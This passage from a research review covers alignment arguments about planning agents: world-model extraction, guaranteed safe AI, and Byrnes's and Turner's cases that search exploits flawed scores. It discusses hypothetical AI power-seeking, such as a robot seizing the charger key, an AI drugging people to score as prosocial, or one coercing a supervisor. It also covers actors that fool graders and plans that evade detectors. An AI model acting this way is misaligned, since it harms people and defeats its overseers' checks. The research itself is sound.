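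Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to be perfect. They require that for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, P(\text{best possible agent achieves } \psi)$$

where the failure rate $\delta$ (delta) is a number from 0 to 1. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

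Given such an agent, their method estimates the probability $p$ that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They prove that the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with no failures, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101, and 0.7 points at a depth of 10,001. The recovered model is therefore more accurate for agents that can carry out longer tasks. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the error at a depth of 101 can be as large as 1.4 points, so the recovered model could put the chance of an accident at zero.

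The method works by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and watching which one it goes for. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give a version that is easy to follow. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on 73% of pulls, and the agent will pull it nine times. It can aim for exactly six openings or exactly seven, and its first action shows which it has chosen. Seven is likelier, so a competent agent picks seven. Offered exactly seven or exactly eight, it again picks seven. It has now switched from the higher number to the lower one, and this switch, at $r = 7$, gives the estimate:

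$$\hat{p} = \frac{r + 0.5}{n + 1} = \frac{7.5}{10} = 0.75$$

Without seeing anyone pull the drawer, the observer has learned roughly how often it opens. With more pulls, the possible switching points are closer together, so the estimate gets more precise.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the method cannot work on an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can be optimal whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

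Richens and colleagues think extracting an agent's world model could help with safety. Several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to check whether a plan is safe, but AI systems may become capable in areas that people cannot model. People could then extract the model from the agent and check plans against it. The extracted model would be most accurate for agents that handle long tasks well, which the researchers consider the most likely to raise safety concerns.

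Recovering such a model is not enough to know what the agent will do with it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also recover an approximation of the real environment, which can differ from what the agent believes. They can recover the agent's beliefs by assuming that it chooses almost optimally according to them. Whether a planning agent's imagined futures explain its behaviour is a separate empirical question.

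The result also takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. It therefore assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal people gave it, which is in doubt when they are checking whether its objective is benign.

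### Certifying a world model piece by piece

Lu and colleagues doubt that real agents can meet the condition in Richens's theorem for very deep goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Intuitively, small shortfalls multiply. An agent that completes each step 99% as often as the best possible agent would complete 500 steps in a row less than 1% as often.

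An agent can nevertheless be excellent at some things. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, a transition being one action in one state and one possible result. They build goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, such as the goals about the drawer. If the agent passes, they certify the transition, and for a failure rate below 0.5 the estimate satisfies

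$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\, p(1-p)$$

In their tests at a depth of 100, this guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 points under the earlier theorem. The improvement is largest when the agent rarely fails. Because the second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, the guarantee can never be tighter than about 3 points when the failure rate is 0.1 and the probability is 50%.

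Lu and colleagues tested whether certification predicts success, using a maze with 625 states and an agent that planned with an incomplete model of it. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This supports the method, but only in a small maze whose designers knew how every move worked.

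The need for that knowledge seriously limits the procedure. Whether a transition passes depends on how the agent's choices compare with the true probability, or with a reliable estimate from a simulator or recorded data. Richens and colleagues hoped to extract models from agents that understood more than their supervisors, but where an agent does understand more, the supervisors would often lack the probabilities needed for certification.

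Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can mislead. If an agent is bad at opening the drawer, an observer who assumes that the agent is competent could conclude that the drawer is jammed, which would make the agent's poor record look almost optimal. The theorem shows that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false world model that makes its performance look good, and it gives a minimum size for the resulting error. Ruling out such models requires an outside check.

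The researchers describe certification as a "scoped audit" that covers only the transitions people have been able to check in a trusted test environment. They make no claim about other transitions, because a failure there could come from a bad world model or bad planning. An owner could restrict the agent to certified transitions, which would make its predictions more reliable but its goal no safer.

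### Proving safety against a separate model

The most formal version of this view is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

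This world model does not have to be the agent's own. Engineers can write it in a language that people can read, and nobody has to decode a neural network to know what it assumes. A simple guarantee would have the form

$$P_M(\text{violation} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

which means that in the world model $M$, an agent following policy $\pi$ violates the specification with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon).

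One way to prove such a claim is with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. Suppose a robot starts in a state with a negative number, every dangerous state has a positive number, and every step from a negative state leads to another negative state. The robot can never reach a dangerous state. Finding a suitable function may be very hard, but another program can check it regardless of how it was found. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the function while people trusted only the checker. For systems that involve chance, similar functions put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

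A proof of this kind would not need to establish what the agent wants. As with LeCun's guardrails, sound rules and correct predictions would stop even an agent that wanted to push plates off the table. Unlike proposals that try to read goals, this approach has the important advantage of covering agents whose goals nobody understands. For the same reason, passing the verifier is no evidence that the agent's objective is benign. The agent might be looking for a harm that the specification leaves out, such as spilling hot soup on a guest.

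The guarantee also gets weaker if the model is wrong. If, at each step, the model's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most $\alpha$ (alpha), the real chance of a violation over $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + H\alpha$$

Suppose engineers use a model to prove that the chance of an accident is below one in a million. If the model can be off by 0.67 percentage points at each step, as in the maze researchers' tests, the real chance over ten steps could be as high as 6.7%. That is a worst case, since errors may cancel out or concern harmless events, but with a model this inaccurate, the proof gives little assurance that the real chance is below one in a million.

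Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a rarely used shortcut, which its world model predicts is safe because the model's training data did not include the forklifts there. A verifier that relied on the model would approve the route. Delgrange wants verification to run throughout learning, with the verifier marking such places as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data. He notes that existing methods either need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. His paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system.

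### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these methods. ARIA originally planned to use world models and proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees comparable to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

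The plan has since changed. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, explains in its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking mathematical models, and made cybersecurity its first application. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, has moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

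Software is a sensible place to start, because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than a physical setting such as a kitchen. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by test teams, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The effort needed for formal verification has so far grown too quickly with the size of the system, and she hopes that AI agents can do much of the work.

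She also writes that as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would have to examine those specs and assumptions closely, and would need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in use. The programme is developing tools to help with this, and monitors that check, while the system runs, whether new observations fit the mathematical model. In the warehouse, a monitor might detect the first forklift and stop the robot from relying on the old prediction.

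The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists robotics in human environments as one possible application and leaves open how quickly the methods can expand beyond cybersecurity.

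## The view that searching over plans defeats the score that judges them

A planner carries out the highest-scoring plan it can find. If a few strange plans score far higher than they should, a weak planner will probably never find them, but a stronger one will find and choose them. Some researchers conclude that inspecting the reward and the plans cannot establish that a capable planning agent has benign goals. An inspector sees how familiar situations are scored, but the search can reach situations that nobody thought to check.

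Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, made this case against LeCun's architecture in 2023, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had published a broader objection in 2022 to any design in which one part of an AI looks for plans that another part will rate highly.

### How ordinary drives become reasons to seek control

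LeCun's paper suggests several things that the intrinsic cost could measure, including hunger, pain and curiosity. For a robot, hunger would be a low battery, and pain might be an overload or dangerous heat. Byrnes argues that each of these drives gives a capable agent a reason to take control of its situation:

- If the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them, or to arrange things so that it can recharge without permission.
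- If it predicts that people might hurt it or fail to protect it, it has a reason to gain power over them.
- If it predicts that people will run out of interesting things for it to do, it has a reason to get free of them and find its own.

AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, has resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal.

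Suppose a household robot loses 100 points if its battery goes flat. If it waits for its owner to plug it in, there is a 5% chance that the owner forgets, so waiting loses it 5 points on average. Taking the key to the charger cupboard loses it 1 point for the effort and removes the risk, so the robot takes the key. Its code has one line about the battery and nothing about keys or owners, so someone could read and approve that line without realizing it would lead the robot to take the key.

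Designers could remove all three drives, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to work at all. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He also considers the objection that people feel hunger and pain and still make lovely colleagues if others treat them well. He answers that most people also value kindness for its own sake. A person who lacks that motive may act kindly only while it benefits them.

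The argument applies to agents that can foresee interference and do something about it. PlaNet can do neither in its simulated control tasks. Designers could also change the robot's choice by adding a penalty for taking the owner's keys, but they would have to anticipate that behavior.

### A prosocial score trained on human labels

LeCun's paper also mentions social drives. The agent's cost would fall when it was among people, when they praised it or when it saw that they were happy, and would rise when they were in pain. Since the paper does not explain how to compute any of this, Byrnes worked out his own version and invited LeCun to correct it:

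1. A robot moves around, perhaps at random, and records video.
2. Paid workers rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people? Are people nearby feeling joy? Is it in their company? Is anyone praising it? Is anyone in pain?
3. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, in which pain counts against the frame and the other four count in its favour.
4. They train a neural network to predict this score for any frame.
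5. They freeze the network, so that it stops learning, and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

The last step satisfies LeCun's requirement that the module not change, but the module would now contain a trained network that nobody can read like a written rule.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. The delirious people keep thanking it for leaving the drips on. If all five questions count equally, this scene scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39, the highest total possible. A pleasant family dinner might score 8 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company and 2 for praise, minus 2 for someone's sore back, for a total of 25. The network may still be predicting the workers' ratings perfectly, because none of the five questions covers whether people agreed to be there.

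Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is likely, though he does not claim that the AI would necessarily start buying heroin. He isn't trying to get any himself, however rewarding it would be. But he sees no strong reason to believe that such failures are unlikely, and someone who wanted to verify the agent would need one.

### Two generalisation problems

A second difficulty, which would remain even with better questions, is that a trained network has to generalise to situations outside its training examples. According to Byrnes, LeCun's design depends on such generalisation in two places.

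The fixed score has to generalise from the frames that workers labelled to everything the agent will perceive. Byrnes imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people, because the films trigger the score just as real happy people do. It starts making its own films and finds that certain textures raise the score enormously, even if the film shows no one happy.

The critic has to generalise from costs the agent has experienced to the costs of plans it has never tried. An agent that can invent technology will consider plans unlike anything in history. If the critic mistakenly gives one of these plans a very low cost, the agent will treat that plan as an excellent solution.

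Byrnes relates these problems to outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment here means that the intrinsic cost tracks what the designers intended. Inner alignment means that plans appeal to the agent only when they will lead to a low intrinsic cost.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by Byrnes, describes agents for which the second problem is worse. These agents cannot use the real reward function to score a hypothetical plan, so they have to learn what to want from rewards they have already received. They generally don't end up wanting the reward itself. For example, a child learns to want sweets because eating them is rewarding. The child may later learn that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, but does not start wanting the signals instead. A gap between the reward and the agent's desires can sometimes be harmless, but someone who inspected only the reward function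 would not know what the agent wants.

Byrnes's *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026) gives another example. In most agents of this type, a part of the reward that has never been triggered doesn't affect the agent's current goals. If a robot has never hurt a cat, its critic has not been trained on the penalty for hurting one. LeCun's intrinsic cost could still penalise an injury that happens within the imagined future, but not one that happens after it ends.

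Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the agent itself seeks out the errors. A planner chooses which situations to bring about, and it prefers those with high scores, even when a score is high by mistake, without needing any wish to deceive. A program that sorts holiday photographs also makes mistakes, but it doesn't choose the pictures it sorts.

As evidence, Byrnes's 2026 FAQ cites images that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published in 2015 after adjusting them to maximise an image classifier's output. The images are bizarre, and without a rule keeping neighbouring pixels similar, they look like random static. This shows how badly a trained score can go wrong when something optimises against it. However, the researchers could change every pixel directly, whereas a robot can only produce scenes through its actions, so it might find such errors harder to exploit.

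One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module probably receives latent states from the world model instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the fixed score generalise better, but saw no reason why it would solve the problem. It could also make labelling much harder. If someone feels physically well but is very upset, the right label may depend on which of the two the latent state represents, and the workers doing the labelling can't tell. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent states may change, while the module that reads them has to stay the same.

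### How the overestimate grows with the search

A simple calculation shows the effect of selection. Suppose a planner draws $N$ plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true worth plus an error. True worth and error both follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 4 points for true worth and 3 for error. The scores are therefore right on average, and they are too low as often as they are too high.

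The winner's score is still too high on average, because a plan is more likely to win if its error happens to be positive. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ points, and errors account for 9/25 of their variance, so

$$\text{average overestimate} = \frac{9}{25} \times 5\, m_N = 1.8\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average size of the largest of $N$ random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. The first four columns of the table give the results in whole points.

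| Plans searched | Winner's score | Winner's true worth | Overestimate | Chance of picking a disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1% |
| 100 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 12 | 7 | over 99.9% |

With errors of this kind, searching more plans still leads to a better choice. The highest-scoring of 10,000 plans falls 7 points short of its score, but it is better than the highest-scoring of 10. This supports Cannell's claim that imperfect parts need not turn an agent towards the wrong goal.

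The last column adds a different kind of error. Suppose one plan in 1,000 resembles the drugged ward, with a score of 40 and a true worth of −100. The agent picks such a plan whenever its search includes one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$ in a search of $N$ plans. On average, an agent that searches 10 plans gains about 4 points, one that searches 100 loses about 2, and one that searches 10,000 loses almost 100.

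An inspector who checked 100 plans at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no disasters and would probably approve the score. The agent would then search 10,000 plans, as PlaNet does for every action, and almost certainly choose a disaster. The example assumes that such plans exist. Much of the disagreement is over whether a real score's errors stay moderate for all plans or become extreme for a few.

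Real planners also use the score to choose which plans to evaluate next, so they may reach an extreme error much sooner than random sampling would, or miss it if no neighbouring plan scores well.

### Why reading the plans may not be enough

People could try to catch a disastrous plan before the agent carries it out. In an online exchange with Byrnes, one reader suggested running an agent's policy inside the world model, checking whether it ended up killing huge numbers of people, and discarding the policy if it looked suspicious.

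Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise a harmful plan. He described a world model with 10 million unlabelled items and a billion connections between them. One connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nothing in the model would indicate this, and a plan would be a list of a few thousand item numbers. He estimated that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second. Having people check each step of an AI that worked at that speed would slow it by many orders of magnitude. An automatic checker would need its own way to recognise a harmful plan.

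Supporters of readable world models hope for tools that would supply the missing labels, and Byrnes accepts that such tools could help a great deal. If people could interpret a trained critic well enough, he writes, they could connect the agent's motivations directly to the designers' intentions, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. He also thinks it is useful to know which part of memory holds the world model and which holds the critic, even if the numbers in both are unreadable. On his argument, inspection could work one day, but there is no reason to rely on it with present tools.

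### Turner's case against aiming for good evaluations

Readable plans would not remove the difficulty if an inspector's approval became the score, because the agent would search for plans the inspector would approve. Turner's argument covers this case too. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said that very few objective functions would avoid catastrophe if an AI used them to grade and select outcomes. In 2022, he argued that the structure of such designs causes the problem.

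In these designs, an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. For example, engineers who want diamonds would train the actor to find plans that the grader predicts will produce many diamonds. Turner points out that if the training works as intended, the actor aims for high grades, and pursues diamonds only where they help it get those grades. A plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous grade achieves this aim better than one that produces diamonds.

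He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. Both children may behave well while she is watching, but only the first has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

Reward tampering is a separate problem from searching for plans that the evaluator overrates. For example, an actor could try to maximise how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein's brain now, but the actor could still search for a plan that he would overrate.

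Turner also rejects the idea that a grade is just a slightly inaccurate measure of diamonds. Suppose one person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones. Turner expects that superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, but that a superintelligent AI aimed at evaluations of diamonds would not.

He was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader that could withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are his own judgement, not experimental results. He accepted that safe graders might exist in theory and that the problem does not arise when designers approve a short list of plans in advance. He also thought it should be manageable when an AI has only a few possible actions. It becomes serious when people want the AI to find good plans they could not have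 specified themselves.

Turner proposed instead that people make the AI care about diamonds directly. In his story, on the second child's first day at school, the boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in maths class and learn less, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He has made a plan, and may have compared it with others, but he was trying to learn more, not to find the thought he would rate most highly. Turner thinks such an agent would also avoid thinking about plans it expected to mislead it.

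This child can still make mistakes. A critic suggested that the child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that the child could overrate such a plan, but answered that he would not be looking for plans that he overrated. In the numerical example, this would mean a search that does not favour errors.

Turner called his story speculative. The child's values in it also come from training, not from a rule that anyone can read, and a readable rule was what made planning agents attractive to people who want to verify goals. People would again have to infer the values from behaviour or find them inside the network. Another reader doubted that agents can avoid evaluations. When an agent has no good behaviour to copy and little opportunity for trial and error, the reader argued, it can make progress only by planning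 against a score it has learned.

### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's critique, replied in 2023 that LeCun's design might be alignable with some changes. One was an "Altruism Controller" that would record how much the prosocial parts of the cost contribute to each kind of plan, compared with drives such as saving power or gaining resources. In a robot, for example, saving power would normally dominate plans for moving an arm, and people's happiness would normally dominate the plan for the day. If a plan for the day depended unusually heavily on gaining resources, the controller would make the agent plan again or reset its planner.

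This could catch the robot that takes the charger key, since its battery drives that plan. It would probably not catch the drugged ward, because nearly all of the ward's score comes from the prosocial questions, so the plan would look exceptionally altruistic to the controller. Leventov conceded that the controller was not an ironclad guarantee, and that it could fail or the robot could tamper with it. He also noted that competing approaches to alignment are not provably safe either.

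He offered "responses" to the two generalisation problems but said they were not solutions. He suggested that the agent should reason from explicit scientific theories, including theories of psychology and ethics, and that people should keep checking that they and the AI agree on these theories. The critic could contain separate modules that judge whether a plan shows good reasoning in each field. He admitted that people disagree about many of these subjects, and he was unsure whether a network could learn them from examples.

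Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write for such a module even if only one opinionated person's views counted, so disagreement was not the main obstacle.

In the comments on Byrnes's critique, Leventov also suggested a way to deal with latent states that change their meaning: slow the world model's learning enough for the critic, the interpretability tools and people's own understanding to keep up. The most abstract parts might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That would make inspection more realistic, but an agent that took years to revise its main ideas would be bad at science. Leventov thought the whole programme could work only with an enormous amount of new science, which people would need AI's help to produce.

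### Searching less hard and penalising unfamiliar plans

In the numerical example, a simpler remedy might be to search fewer plans. An agent that considers 10 plans instead of 10,000 picks a disaster only 1% of the time, but its ordinary plans are worth 5 points instead of 12. The risk also builds up with every decision. If the agent draws 10 new plans each time, the chance that it has picked at least one disaster reaches 63% after 100 decisions.

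Another version, called a quantilizer, keeps the large search but picks at random from the best tenth of the plans. Among 10,000 plans, about 10 are disasters, and all of them fall in the best 1,000, so the chance of picking one is again about 1%. Searching more plans does not raise this chance, but the quantilizer is safe only if disasters are very rare among the plans it starts from. It also gives up much of the benefit of searching hard, because an ordinary plan from the best tenth is worth about 6 points on average.

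Designers could also penalise plans that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those on which they trained the score. The agent would then maximise

$$S - \beta U$$

where $S$ is the score, $U$ measures how unfamiliar the plan is, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an ordinary plan has a score of 16 and an unfamiliarity of 2, and the drugged ward has a score of 40 and an unfamiliarity of 30. With $\beta = 1$, the ordinary plan wins by 14 to 10. But an excellent new idea with a score of 35 and an unfamiliarity of 30 gets only 5, so the agent rejects it too. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new idea beats the ordinary plan by 20 to 15, but the ward beats both with 25.

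In 2023, Byrnes saw the beginnings of a promising research direction in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but he did not know how to turn it into a plausible plan, and he expected the obvious versions to cripple an agent's ability to learn and do research. In his 2026 FAQ, he predicted that owners would eventually be disappointed with the results and turn the penalty down, because the main attraction of agents that search is that they find new ideas. This objection is much weaker for a warehouse robot that only has to carry boxes along known routes. A penalty also depends on a good measure of unfamiliarity, and if that measure is itself a trained network, the search can exploit its errors too.

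Some readers of the FAQ proposed a stronger judge instead. One argued that a capable language model, with tools for reading the agent's internals, should find detecting cheating easier than the agent would find cheating. Byrnes pointed to KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. In 2022, researchers trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. This shows that a judge can be far more skilled than its opponent and still have weaknesses that training can find, although KataGo had no tools for reading its opponents' internals.

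### Byrnes's position in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes has since extended his critique beyond LeCun. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), he agreed with the forecast that powerful future AI will learn from rewards and have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. But he strongly disagreed that people already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, argues that using AIs to help supervise other AIs is unlikely to solve the problem.

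By February 2026, he expected a superintelligence to be "a ruthless sociopath" unless someone invented new techniques (*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*). The July FAQ applies the warning to any AGI that chooses its actions by searching or by learning from rewards, and lists AMI Labs among the groups trying to build one. It excludes current language models, which he thinks choose their actions mostly by imitating people.

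The FAQ suggests testing a proposed reward by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. An agent that ruthlessly maximised how often a supervisor pressed an "approve" button might kidnap the supervisor's children to force more presses, even though the reward seems to encourage helpfulness. Byrnes thinks every common-sense reward people have suggested to him would fail this test or is too vague to judge. His test can expose a bad reward, but a reward that passes may still have a flaw that nobody has thought of.

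He also answers the objection, which he associates with views like Turner's, that trained agents don't literally maximise their reward. He agrees that they don't, but says this does not make them kind. An agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences or want a mixture of many things, and still not care whether people live or die.

Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because human brains also choose actions through search and reward, yet people are often compassionate. In 2023, he called this argument decent but not airtight, since kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. He wants researchers to stop making these agents more capable until someone has a much better plan for making them friendly.

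## Does a safe imagined future mean a safe real one?

LeCun's guardrails, Cannell's utility function and the proofs in guaranteed safe AI all evaluate a plan by the future that a world model predicts for it. If the prediction is wrong, the plan is approved or rejected because of a future that won't happen. Every learned model makes some mistakes, and its accuracy on the plans that the planner picks matters more than its average accuracy. Cannell thought such mistakes would not turn an agent towards a wrong goal, while Byrnes expected a search to select for them. Tian and colleagues measured how often a search picks a plan whose outcome the model predicts wrongly.

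### Carrying out the plan after every round of search

Researchers usually test a planner by counting how often the agent succeeds with replanning. Replanning lets the agent recover from a bad plan, so this count does not show how often a single search ends badly. Tian and colleagues ran each planner once per problem with its usual settings. After every round of search, they ran the plan the planner would have returned at that point in a simulator, from the starting position. They then compared the plan's predicted cost, which is the distance from the imagined final state to the goal, with its true cost, which is the same distance for the state the simulator reached.

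A plan is called genuine if it reaches the goal, and adversarial if the model wrongly predicts that it will. The term "adversarial" comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier get them wrong.

In Wall, the study's main task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method was used with the DINO-WM world model to plan for 148 of these problems. The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 rounds (the released setting) and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse.

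During the 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but by the last round it had replaced that plan with a failing one in 64 of them. The researchers could compare the model's scores for the two plans in 61 of these cases, and the model scored the failing plan better in all 61.

Dividing 64 by 122 gives an adversarial rate of 52%. Tian and colleagues worked out this rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner:

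| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the last round | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
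| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In Cube a robot arm moves a cube, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. PushT involves pushing a block, and TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks. In seven combinations of model and task, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. So a longer search does much more damage in some combinations than in others, and the same world model can appear in both groups.

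Replanning helps a good deal on Wall. The released settings stop each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and the agent then solves 88% of the problems by its second plan. On Cube, replanning raises success only from 64% to 70%. A second plan also doesn't help if the first has already broken something.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels record only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. The planner exploited this error with actions that were too large. When they trained the model further on corrected labels, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 82%.

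The faulty model's error was normal on its validation data, the recordings that engineers hold back from training to test a model, so someone who checked only that error would have approved the model.

### Telling failing plans from good ones

Tian and colleagues tested several automatic scores for spotting adversarial plans from their imagined futures, using problems that the planner had already solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

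| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other scores for unfamiliar predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Two further scores instead measured whether the planned actions were unusually large. They reached 0.61 and 0.63 on Wall but no more than 0.56 on Cube.

The scores do badly because the planner has already selected for what they measure. It keeps plans whose imagined futures end at the goal, whether or not the plans actually work. The imagined endings also look realistic. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be, as did 95% of those on Cube.

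This is a problem for checking plans by making the world model readable, because even a person who could read these imagined futures perfectly would see the agent reaching its goal. It also weakens the proposal to penalise unfamiliar plans, at least when unfamiliarity is measured only from predicted states.

Restricting the agent to actions of a normal size only partly solves the problem. It cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where 97% of the actions were already within the normal range, the rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

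Tian and colleagues also measured how much the planner's preferences depended on the model's errors. They carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round on Wall and compared the differences in predicted cost with the differences in true cost. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two plans was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing plans mostly because of the model's errors.

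### The round-trip check

A planned action and its predicted result should be consistent. Suppose a plan pushes an agent to the right with a total force of 10, but the model's predicted states before and after the push are only as far apart as a total force of 6 would put them in reality. The mismatch suggests that the prediction is wrong, even if both states look realistic.

Tian and colleagues use a round-trip check to look for such mismatches. They trained a small network $g$ on real recordings to estimate what the agent did between two successive latent states. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. For example, moving left and then right can end in the same place as moving right and then left. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. When they tried to recover the individual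 actions on TwoRoom, the network did no better than guessing their average.

The planner then adds the mismatch to the predicted cost $\hat{c}$:

$$\tilde{c} = \hat{c} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat{z}_k,\hat{z}_{k+1}) - s_k\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of blocks in the plan, $s_k$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With a planned force of 10 and a recovered force of 6, that block would add $4^2 = 16$ to the sum. The penalty does not have to identify every adversarial plan, as long as it is larger for the best adversarial plan than for the best genuine one by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference.

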